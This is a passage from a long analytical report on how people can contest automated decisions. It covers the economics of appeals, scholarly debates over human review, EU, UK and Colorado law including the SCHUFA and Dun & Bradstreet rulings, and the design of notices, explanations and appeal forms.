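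The invented bank that screened a million payments and stopped 4,995 honest ones faces the same choice. Spending an extra 10 pence on checking each payment would cost £100,000. If all 4,995 honest customers complained, reviewing their complaints at £10 each would cost about £50,000, and the reviewers would see every wrongly stopped payment.

For this to work, the right people have to complain. A person appeals if

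*p* × *B* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *B* is what winning is worth to them and *c* is everything the appeal costs them, including their time. Suppose that getting an account back is worth 100. A wronged person has a 0.8 chance of winning, and a person the system rightly caught has a 0.1 chance, because reviewers sometimes slip. The appeal is worth 80 to the wronged person and 10 to the other, so any cost between 10 and 80 makes only the wronged person appeal. The operator can set that cost through a fee or through effort, such as having to find and upload a document.

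Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), objected that the sorting undermines itself. If only wronged people appeal, a sensible judge will notice this and grant every appeal. The rightly caught person's chance of winning then rises from 0.1 towards 1, so an appeal becomes worth nearly 100 to him, and at a cost of 50 he will appeal too. Shavell had seen the problem and proposed procedural rules forbidding judges to infer anything from the fact of an appeal, but Schwartz thought a rational judge would not follow them. An operator with thousands of appeals can check for this more easily than a court can, by including cases whose answers it already knows and seeing whether its reviewers grant appeals they should reject.

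The sorting also fails when people have different amounts at stake. Suppose a scammer expects to make 2,000 from a reinstated account. With the same 0.1 chance of winning, his appeal is worth 200, so he appeals at any cost below that. Any cost high enough to deter him also deters the honest user, who gives up at 80.

Even a low fee can keep honest users from appealing. An appeal with a fee of 20 may cost someone 90 once she has lost a day's wages and paid a translator, and then she will not appeal however good her case is. Most of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud never appealed. Missing notices explain part of that, but the time and paperwork an appeal takes probably explain some of it too.

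Raising the price is therefore the wrong fix, and better reviewers would help more. If they cut the scammer's chance from 0.1 to 0.02, his appeal would be worth 40, and any cost between 40 and 80 would again deter him but not the honest user. The operator can also ask for something that is easy for her to provide and hard for him, such as a payslip that she already has and he would have to forge. Schwartz doubted that courts could make illegitimate appeals much more expensive than legitimate ones. Documents do this to some extent, but less as forgery gets easier.

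### Abuse and cost

Reversing a correct decision can harm other people. Huq points out that releasing a defendant whom a risk tool rightly flagged may lead to a violent crime, and that paying an undeserving claimant uses money meant for someone in need. Advocates of appeals tend to count the wronged people whom appeals help and overlook these harms.

An operator can lift some restrictions during an appeal and keep others. A platform can let someone download her photographs while still barring her from advertising. A bank can hold the disputed payment and leave the rest of the account open. The operator then loses little if the appellant is a scammer, and an honest appellant can get on with her life in the meantime. Where lifting even some restrictions is dangerous, as with a violent defendant, the reviewer should demand more evidence before reversing the decision, and more wronged people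 will lose their appeals as a result.

Cost is a serious objection for services that make huge numbers of small decisions. If a platform removes a billion posts a year, users appeal 1% of the removals and a reviewer spends five minutes on each appeal, the 10 million appeals take about 830,000 hours, or the work of roughly 460 full-time staff. A very large company can afford this. An hour-long hearing for each appeal would take more than 5,500 staff, which is hard to justify for deleted comments. It makes more sense to recheck comments automatically and reserve careful human review for cases such as frozen wages and closed businesses.

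Operators also adopt these systems because they save money. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of the department that ran its public benefits by 43% after automating them, and that Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers. An agency that saves this much can afford to spend part of the savings on reviewing the cases its software gets wrong. Without review, the people the system wrongly flagged bear the losses from its mistakes.

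### Would a better machine be enough?

Huq argues that people need a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" more than they need a human one, so he would spend the money on improving the machine. Calibration usually means that predicted risks match actual rates, so the predicted outcome happens for about 15% of the people given a 15% risk. Huq uses the word more broadly, for a system that avoids flawed training data, meets the industry's usual standards of performance and respects due process, privacy and equality.

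His evidence is that people who overrule a statistical tool often make its results less accurate, as studies of probation officers who adjusted risk scores found. Differences between federal judges' sentences grew sharply after 2005, when the US Supreme Court let judges depart more freely from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who then chose which pipes to check found far fewer.

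Huq argues that limiting human review to people who lose does not solve the problem. He expects wealth, education and class to be better predictors of who appeals than whether the person is in the right, and he expects some undeserving claimants to win. The law also often fixes in advance which facts count, which may leave a claimant with nothing useful to add.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a system can have the wrong value for a relevant fact. Under Robodebt, the department had only an average of the claimant's earnings, while the claimant sometimes had the payslip. The studies of overruling, as Huq describes them, also concern officials who replace a score with their own judgement, which is different from an appellant producing a document that the software never had.

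Huq says that a wrong decision is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions. But those courts also let convicted people appeal, and accepting that a system will make some errors is no reason to leave a known error in place. Even a well-calibrated system doesn't show which of the people it flags are innocent. The invented bank could know precisely that only 15% of its flagged payments were fraudulent, and the honest customers who made the other 85% would still be waiting for their money. Huq could reasonably reply that a bank that knew this should not block payments on such weak evidence, and he would be right when the penalty is severe.

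Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, rejects the whole comparison. He argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights on the basis of a calculation that they would be "better off". This will not persuade anyone who thinks that accuracy protects vulnerable people. A compromise seems possible, since Huq argues against a right to a human decision and sets aside the idea that a machine cannot take new evidence. A well-calibrated machine that asked Catherine Taylor for her side of the story would give both Pasquale and Huq most of what they want. Whether a human reviewer would do better depends largely on how the operator sets up the review.

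### Individual mistakes and faulty systems

Another objection is that appeals deal with mistakes one at a time. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that regulators keep demanding more procedural rights for individual users because they picture social media moderation as a kind of court, where moderators judge one post after another. The decisions that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its filters, trains its moderators and chooses which errors to tolerate. Douek thinks individual rights can become "accountability theater", which looks like control but changes very little.

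Waldman (2022) explains in *Shifting the Content Moderation Paradigm*, an admiring review of Douek's article, that when a moderator restores one post, the faulty training that led to its removal remains. Douek's remedies include audits, more open data, and staff who work on fair moderation separately from departments with other priorities.

Claimants won cases against Robodebt at the tribunal, but the scheme kept using income averaging. The court case that ended the scheme was also an individual challenge, so individual challenges can fix a system if somebody is required to apply the ruling to everyone else in the same position.

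Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that individual decisions are part of the system Douek wants to understand, and that treating the two as alternatives endangers procedural protections that users and scholars fought for. She also disputes that earlier scholars ignored the system. Kaminski and Urban likewise want the individual right as well as audits and other general controls.

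Klonick seems right about this on practical grounds, because an audit that relies on the operator's own records will repeat the mistakes in those records, and the affected people can supply what is missing. But appeals come from people with the time and confidence to complain, so an operator that studied only its appeals would learn least about the people it harms most. It needs random checks as well.

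### Who carries the burden

Even a good channel for responding makes work for someone who may just have lost her income. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems in areas such as education, welfare and policing, using court documents, official statements and press reports. The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, groups of workers or professionals, and sometimes regulators. The organisations they challenged resisted in six recurring ways: denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting who could challenge them, defending the system as the right choice, withholding information, and making small or slow concessions. Air Canada, for example, argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individuals who sued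 over an algorithm that had cut their home care, but resisted changing the algorithm.

In Idaho, claimants challenged the formula the state used to set their Medicaid care budgets. The state said the formula was a trade secret, so the claimants argued that they had never had a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had still not fully introduced it. By contrast, the British government dropped an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams within months in 2020. Pi and colleagues attribute such quick results to immediate harm, a clearly responsible institution and a cheap alternative. They studied disputes that left a public record, so their work cannot show how many people gave up earlier.

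Acting together can make a challenge affordable. Suppose that experts would charge 50,000 to find out what is wrong with a system, and that each of 1,000 people has an appeal worth 80. No one person would pay that fee, but together the appeals are worth 80,000. Citron identified a similar problem in the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which American courts use to decide how much procedure the government owes a person. The test weighs the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit, so examining the software is likely to look too expensive for one claimant, even though it would also benefit everyone else whom the same code misjudges.

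An operator can still break up a group by paying its members one at a time. Shavell (2010) notes that appellants may not benefit from a ruling in the way society does, for instance when it makes new law. A claimant offered a refund today has little reason to hold out for a ruling on the method. Large groups can also fail. Opponents of face recognition in São Paulo's metro formed a visible coalition, but the authorities maintained that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it.

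Removing the channel would not relieve anyone of this burden, since people would bear the same loss with no way to contest it. The operator can do more of the work instead. Kaminski and Urban study an American law that lets credit card customers dispute a charge in writing. The card company must then investigate and cannot collect the disputed sum in the meantime. People also want help making their case. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* describes 21 interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. The participants, who had rented out their homes, asked for cooperation in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible.

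### Yield signals and opt-outs

Some yield signals correct errors, and others change the facts. A customer who answers "yes" to her bank's text message is telling it that its suspicion was wrong. When a soldier raises his hands to a drone, its operator was right that he was an enemy, but once he has surrendered he is hors de combat, or out of the fight, and the law protects him from attack. Even a perfectly accurate targeting system would therefore have to notice his signal. Douek's objection is also weak here, since only the signal can protect this soldier, though an audit may protect later ones.

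Nobody can charge a fee for a surrender that takes a few seconds, so Shavell's method of sorting people by price is not available. But a soldier who surrenders gives up his weapon and his freedom, which discourages many, though not all, false surrenders. A thief who answers "yes" to a text message on a stolen phone gives up nothing.

An opt-out does not correct errors, because the person leaves before the system has decided anything. The case for it rests mostly on respect, and Huq's objection is strongest here. He reads the European right not to be subject to solely automated decisions as a broad opt-out, and someone who uses it may swap an accurate machine for a less accurate official. If only that person bears the risk, the choice seems to be theirs, much as a patient may refuse a treatment. If the mistakes would harm other people, the person's preference should count for much less. Opt-outs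 also differ from appeals in what they cost the operator. Better software reduces the number of justified appeals, but an operator that offers an opt-out has to keep a staffed alternative open however good its software becomes and however few people opt out.

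## What does the law already require?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In practice it works more like a right of appeal than the broad opt-out Huq takes it to be. Newer laws in the EU, Britain and Colorado partly overlap with it, but they differ on when a person is entitled to anything.

### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

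Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", meaning one that nobody plays a real part in making, if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right belongs to individuals, so a limited company cannot use it when software turns down its loan application.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, treats the right in Article 22 of the GDPR as a general ban, although the wording suggests that people have to claim it. An operator can therefore breach the ban even if nobody complains. The practical reason, Helbing writes in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, is that operators could otherwise count on people not knowing about the right or not enforcing it.

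Paragraph 2 lifts the ban if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's introductory text mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise, so a government can pass a statute that lets software decide cases of suspected benefit fraud.

Paragraph 3 sets the minimum safeguards for decisions that rest on a contract or on consent. The person must be able to state their point of view, contest the decision and get someone at the operator to intervene. The paragraph does not cover decisions that a law authorises, but the CJEU has held that any such law must guarantee the same three safeguards.

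Under paragraph 4, these decisions may not be based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

Only the consent exception lets a person opt out, by refusing consent. Under the other two, they can't stop the software from deciding and can only challenge the result. Article 22 does not require the operator to suspend its decision during the challenge, and the reviewer can be one of the operator's own employees. If a person says the operator's data are wrong, however, another article lets them stop the operator from using the disputed data while it checks.

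### When a refused loan counts

Suppose a woman applies for a 5,000-euro loan on a bank's website, and the bank's software refuses her without any employee being involved. Article 22 applies, and the regulation's introductory text gives nearly the same example. The bank therefore needs an exception. It will probably argue that the automated refusal was necessary for entering into a contract, which is debatable, since an employee could have read the application. If the bank wins that argument, or if she had explicitly consented, she can ask for an employee to review her case. She can also explain that the unpaid bill on her file belongs to someone with the same name, and dispute the refusal.

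Now suppose the software only produces a score. A loan officer reads it alongside the applicant's payslips and bank statements and refuses the loan. The officer has the authority to override the score and sometimes does. Article 22 does not apply, so the applicant has no right under it to have the decision reviewed, even if the score was badly wrong and influenced the officer. She can still ask to see her data and have mistakes corrected, because those rights don't depend on how the bank decided.

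The article also would not normally apply if the software had decided only whether to show her an advertisement for the loan, because the effect would be too small.

### SCHUFA: the score can be the decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it harder to tell who made the lending decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

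If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing, the loan applicant would have had nobody to ask about her score. SCHUFA would have owed her no special explanation, and the lender could not have explained a score it did not calculate.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception covered it. The German court doubted that any did, because the national law on credit scores regulated how businesses use them, not how agencies produce them.

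### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the operator must explain

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. An Austrian case tested how much explanation that requires. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

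An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the agency had already done its duty. CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed: her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency had described its method truthfully.

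The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court found in CK's favour. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the operator must describe the procedure it actually applied so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may help to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that a full account of every step is not enough either, because the explanation must be intelligible and fit the individual case.

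Operators can no longer withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. They must give the protected information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This would have helped the claimants in Idaho's care-budget dispute. But CK's experience shows that the process can take years, and few people will spend that long in court over a 10-euro phone contract.

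### Changes in the EU up to December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Austrian chamber of labour, says the Commission aims to move Article 22 away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made the same criticism.

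The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. According to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, the compromise text kept the ban with its limited exceptions. It also clarified that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The woman who applied for a loan online would then lose her best argument against the bank's use of the contract exception, though she would keep her right to human intervention.

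The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. Once it does, the two must negotiate a joint text, so Article 22 still applies in its original wording.

A separate regulation amending the AI Act, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after the EU published it. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

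The delay makes it unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act already applies. Under that article, when an operator bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the operator must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This holds even if a human makes the final decision. The amendment postponed the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter but depends on it to determine which systems are high-risk, so an operator is likely to object if someone invokes the right before December 2027.

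Article 86 also has a large gap for people accused of fraud. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring but exempts software for detecting financial fraud, so a customer whose bank freezes her account because of a fraud score has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

### More protection for platform workers

Drivers and couriers who work through apps will have stronger rights than bank customers. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers decisions that automated systems take or support, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by involving an employee. It also requires a person to make certain decisions, including whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a request for review in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

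According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years. Human review can change outcomes only under roughly these conditions.

Linklaters' *EU* (2024) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warns that they have significant leeway in how they do so. A driver in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait, because a directive binds governments and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

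### Britain drops the general ban

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules cover decisions from 5 February 2026, the date set by *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026). Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

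A British bank no longer needs to show that automation is necessary for a contract before letting software refuse a loan. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, get a person to intervene and contest the result. The ban on such decisions still applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, with exceptions.

The British rules may work about as well as Article 22 for people who complain, but they protect people who would never complain less well. Article 22's ban makes the operator justify automating a person's case even if that person doesn't object, whereas the British safeguards help only people who use them, and Michigan's experience suggests that many would not. But the ban also stops operators from automating decisions that software makes faster and perhaps better, and most applicants for a small loan probably want a quick answer.

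Under the Act, if telling a suspect about an automated decision would prejudice a police inquiry, the police may withhold the usual safeguards, but only if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with a person meaningfully involved. A similar rule could help customers whose accounts a bank has frozen.

### Colorado's twice-delayed law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. The state delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, while the law faced a federal court challenge and heavy criticism from industry (Lowenstein Sandler). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

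Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay it. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. Businesses must give notice before using the technology. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* reports that they must also explain an adverse outcome in plain language within 30 days.

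The law's remedies are weaker than its broad trigger suggests. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that people can correct inaccurate data but can get human review only in some cases, and that the law exempts many of the businesses most likely to use these tools. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so someone whom a business ignores cannot sue under it and depends on the attorney general to take up her case.

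### The laws compared

Some channels have their own rules, such as the Digital Services Act for social media, the opt-out provisions in California and China, and the law of war for surrender. The table covers the more general rules.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | Platform Work Directive | UK Articles 22A–22D | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with a serious effect | Seriously harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system's output | Decision about a platform worker that software takes or supports | Serious decision without meaningful human involvement | Consequential decision that software materially influences |
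| Notice | That automated decision-making exists | That the operator uses a high-risk system on the person | What systems the platform uses | That the operator has made such a decision | Before the technology is used |
| Explanation | Procedure and principles applied, in plain terms | System's role and main elements of the decision | Reasons, in writing for suspensions and closures | Information about the decision | Plain-language account after an adverse outcome |
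| Human review | On request | None | On request | On request | In some cases |
| Deadline | One month to answer a request, extendable by two | None | Two weeks to answer a request for review | 30 days to acknowledge a complaint | 30 days to explain |
| Enforcer | Data protection authorities and courts | Market surveillance authorities | Data protection authorities and national courts | Data protection regulator and courts | Attorney general |
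| Applies | Since May 2018 | Unclear before 2 December 2027 | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Since 5 February 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

### When a person signs off

The rights in Article 22 apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An operator can escape the ban, the duty to offer a review and the special duty to explain by putting an employee between the software and the outcome. Hiring someone to click "approve" costs little, and the affected person usually cannot see whether the employee did anything else.

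The people who lose these rights may need them as much as anyone. In Michigan, reviewers reversed thousands of fraud findings that staff had helped to make. Under a rule like Article 22, each accused person would first have had to show that the employee's role in the decision was too small to count.

European regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines revised in 2018, which say that a token gesture is not enough and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

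The SCHUFA ruling suggests looking at results. If a bank's officers refuse 990 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score, a court would probably treat the score as the decision, even if an officer signed each refusal. If they refuse 600, it probably would not. It is unclear what a court would decide at 850. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, notes that the CJEU relied heavily on the German court's account of what lenders do with a low score, so another court with different evidence could reach a different result. A commentary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the ruling is hard to apply where a score is only one factor and doesn't determine the outcome.

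A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers are rubber-stamping, because an officer who studies every file will also agree with an excellent score nearly every time. Workload helps tell the two apart. Someone who closes 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is not enough to read a bank statement and think about it.

Businesses have a reasonable case for keeping the trigger narrow. Large organisations now use software somewhere in almost every important decision, and a duty to reconsider all of them would be expensive and would include decisions that a competent employee had already made properly. Businesses also need to know in advance which rules apply to them, and a test based on how often their staff disagree with a score can only be applied afterwards.

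Britain has tried to settle the question by writing "meaningful human involvement" into statute. In judging whether involvement is meaningful, decision-makers must consider, among other things, how far a decision rests on profiling (software's assessment of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour). Ministers can issue regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or does not count as meaningful. That could give businesses certainty, but it would also let a government decide that very little involvement is enough. The Act already sets a low standard for the intelligence services, where a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

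Colorado's law, Article 86 and the Platform Work Directive avoid most of this problem because their rights still apply when a person signs off on the decision. Operators can still argue about whether the software mattered, especially under Colorado's word "materially". But the affected person is better placed in that argument, because an operator's records will usually show what the score was and contain little evidence of how much thought an employee gave the decision.

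The broader trigger seems right for explanations and corrections, which are fairly cheap to provide and help people spot a wrong score even when an employee has relied on it in good faith. The case for a second human review is weaker if a competent person has already considered the evidence. An operator that wants to skip the review for that reason should have to prove that a competent person did so, since the operator holds the logs and staffing figures.

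## How is an appeal built so that it can change the decision?

Most laws on automated decisions entitle people to contest them but leave operators to work out how. Suppose Ana earns 1,100 euros a month and applies to renew a housing benefit worth 600. Anyone earning up to 1,500 qualifies. The agency's software adds 700 euros in wages earned by another woman with the same name, calculates Ana's income as 1,800 and refuses the application. Her rent is due in three weeks. She has an obvious case, but she can still lose it at almost any point before the refusal is corrected.

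### Notice and reasons

The agency first has to reach Ana. A letter can go to an old address, as happened in Michigan, or arrive without the reader taking it in. In a pilot for *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), 34 people whom moderators had banned from r/pics, a Reddit community for sharing pictures, completed an appeal form. Eleven answered that they did not know the reason for their ban, although the moderators' message had included it. The researchers then made the form begin by asking people to copy out the reason. The agency could likewise ask Ana to confirm or correct the income figure in her letter, so that she reads it.

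Landau and colleagues want notices detailed enough to show how the agency reached the decision and what a person must present to contest it. A notice that gives only "Your income is too high" as the reason does neither. If the notice lists 700 euros from a cleaning company where Ana has never worked, she can spot the mistake.

An agency may also give reasons other than the real ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of justifications that an agency writes afterwards to discourage appeals, and notes that explanations by human officials carry the same risk. Good records protect against this. Landau and colleagues ask agencies to keep each version of their software, so that the same inputs produce the same output when someone challenges the decision. A reviewer can then rerun Ana's case and check whether the wages in the letter caused the refusal.

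### Why an explanation may not be enough

Researchers often propose giving people a counterfactual explanation, a change to their details that would have reversed the result, such as "with 2,000 more income you would have been accepted". It is easy to produce and understand, and it doesn't expose the model's workings. It helps a borrower whom the bank rightly refused, because it tells her what to change before she applies again. But a borrower whom the bank wrongly refused needs evidence of the mistake, and telling her to earn 2,000 more doesn't provide any.

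Even an absurd counterfactual does not prove that a refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found an applicant whom the model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk, so the model is plainly wrong somewhere, but the error may be in accepting the larger loan rather than in refusing the smaller one.

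Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and it refuses a man whose chance is 20%. He finds that its model accepts a nearly identical applicant whose chance is 26%. By the bank's own rule, the mistake was accepting the other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a counterfactual like this one conflicts with common sense, it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case, and most models have errors somewhere. Their example also came from an unusually bad model, which got 68% of cases right when accepting everyone would have got 70%. Better models should produce fewer absurd results, leaving applicants with even less evidence for an appeal.

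A counterfactual might still help Ana by luck. If the agency tells her that she would have qualified with 300 euros less income, she will notice that she already earns much less than that, but if it tells her that she would have qualified with a second child, she learns nothing useful. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes this point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio, and concludes that the bank would do better to show her its record and ask whether it is right.

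### Three kinds of evidence that can defeat a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should change an operator's mind by the operator's own standards: wrong input values, relevant facts that the model left out, and equally good models that give different results.

Ana has evidence that an input value was wrong. If the agency trusts its software, it has to accept the result it gets from the correct figures, and the software approves her when 1,800 is corrected to 1,100. This argument works only if the correction changes the result. If Ana had earned 1,600, removing the false wages would not help her.

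A student whom a school accuses of cheating may have to rely on a fact the software did not use. Suppose that 90% of essays with her score are written by AI, and that the school acts when this figure is above 80%. She produces a version history showing three weeks of drafts, which honest students are 30 times as likely to have as cheats are. The odds that she cheated were 9 to 1 and are now 9 to 30, or a probability of about 23%, so the school should drop the accusation. The software may still have made the best possible use of the information it had. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that operators will find such evidence hard to handle, because they rarely have a model that includes it. The student has to argue that it matters, and somebody has to judge how much, knowing that people submit only the evidence that favours them.

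Disagreement between models is a less familiar ground for appeal. Building a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start its training. A bank that repeated the process would get other models that were about as accurate overall but disagreed about particular applicants. Suppose it trains 100 models, of which 40 accept a certain man and 60 refuse him. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 of them have got him wrong. In general, if a share *a* of the models accepts him, the chance that a randomly chosen one misjudges him is at least

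min(*a*, 1 − *a*).

Freiesleben and colleagues treat a high value as grounds for contesting the decision, unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its own model. The value is good evidence that the bank's method is unreliable for this man, but weaker evidence that the bank should have lent to him. A vote among the 100 models would still refuse him, so having somebody examine his case seems fairer than approving the loan automatically.

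The formula can also give a low figure for a strong case. If 95 of the 100 models would have accepted him and the bank happened to use one of the five that refused, he has an excellent complaint, yet the formula gives only 5%. He needs to know how the models split and which side the bank's model was on.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* takes a slightly more positive view of counterfactuals, mainly because it requires only that the information be enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues require it to be enough to overturn the decision. For the refused loan of 1,344, the information could easily be enough for a review but not for a reversal. The paper also covers discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. If a job applicant learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", she has evidence of discrimination,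 because her race should have made no difference.

A counterfactual is usually only part of the case. The paper discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose personality test results counted against him when he applied for low-skill jobs. A counterfactual could show that the tests had cost him an interview. He would also have to show that his disorder explained the results and was irrelevant to the work, and his past job reports could help him do so.

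Getting the right counterfactual is another problem. An employer's software might treat white women and Black men fairly but reject Black women, so checking two characteristics takes three counterfactuals, one for each and one for both together, and checking five takes 31. An employer could also choose to disclose the one that reveals the least. The paper therefore suggests letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Unlimited questions could let someone copy the model or work out other people's private data. Case workers are expensive, and in a case like Ana's, showing her the record would be cheaper and more useful.

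### Submitting the evidence

Ana's evidence is her payslips and a statement from the tax office. The agency should tell her that these would settle the matter, unlike the Dutch tax authority, which left parents to guess what evidence they needed. It should also accept facts that its software never considers. Landau and colleagues give the example of "medical necessity", a legal standard that a person must be able to meet in ways the programmers did not anticipate.

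Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, add practical requirements such as support for several languages, fee waivers and help with the process. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that the AI software that explains a decision could provide some of that help by telling claimants who cannot afford a lawyer what further evidence would strengthen their appeal.

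But each question on a form makes appealing more work. After their pilot, Atreja and colleagues measured the effect in a field experiment on r/pics, which had more than 29 million members and a small team of volunteer moderators. Between April and August 2022, they randomly assigned 880 people who appealed against permanent bans to two groups. The 438 in the control group wrote to the moderators as usual. A bot asked the other 442 to fill in a form first, and hid their messages from the moderators until they did. The form asked them to describe the rule they had broken, explain their behaviour, consider what they would do differently and pick which of five comments the community should allow. Half of those who finished took less than five minutes.

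Only 131 of the 442 finished the form, which cut the moderators' reading by 70%. Moderators still granted 42 appeals in this group, against 48 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only five of the 57 people in this group whose first message was toxic completed the form, so it also kept out most of the abuse. Moderators replied to 80% of the appeals they saw in the form group and 60% in the control group.

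The study also used 6,543 earlier appeals to predict, from each person's first message, how likely the appeal was to succeed. People with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form, much as Shavell's model of appeals would suggest.

The experiment shows that a short form can save moderators a lot of work, but it does not show that the form is harmless to appellants. So few appeals succeeded that the form's effect could be anything from a modest increase in successful appeals to the loss of about half of them. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the people who gave up were insincere or toxic, but the researchers' software did not classify the first messages of 259 of those 311 people as toxic, and the moderators never saw their appeals. The form was only in English, and the researchers did not collect the data that would show whether it put off some groups more than others.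 They also tested it in only one community, where a banned person can still look at the pictures.

The questions would also have been wrong for Ana. Reddit moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to reinstate people who apologised, so the form asked appellants to reflect on their conduct, but someone who has done nothing wrong has no misconduct to reflect on. A form meant to catch false positives should show her the disputed figure and ask what is wrong with it.

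### Suspending the penalty

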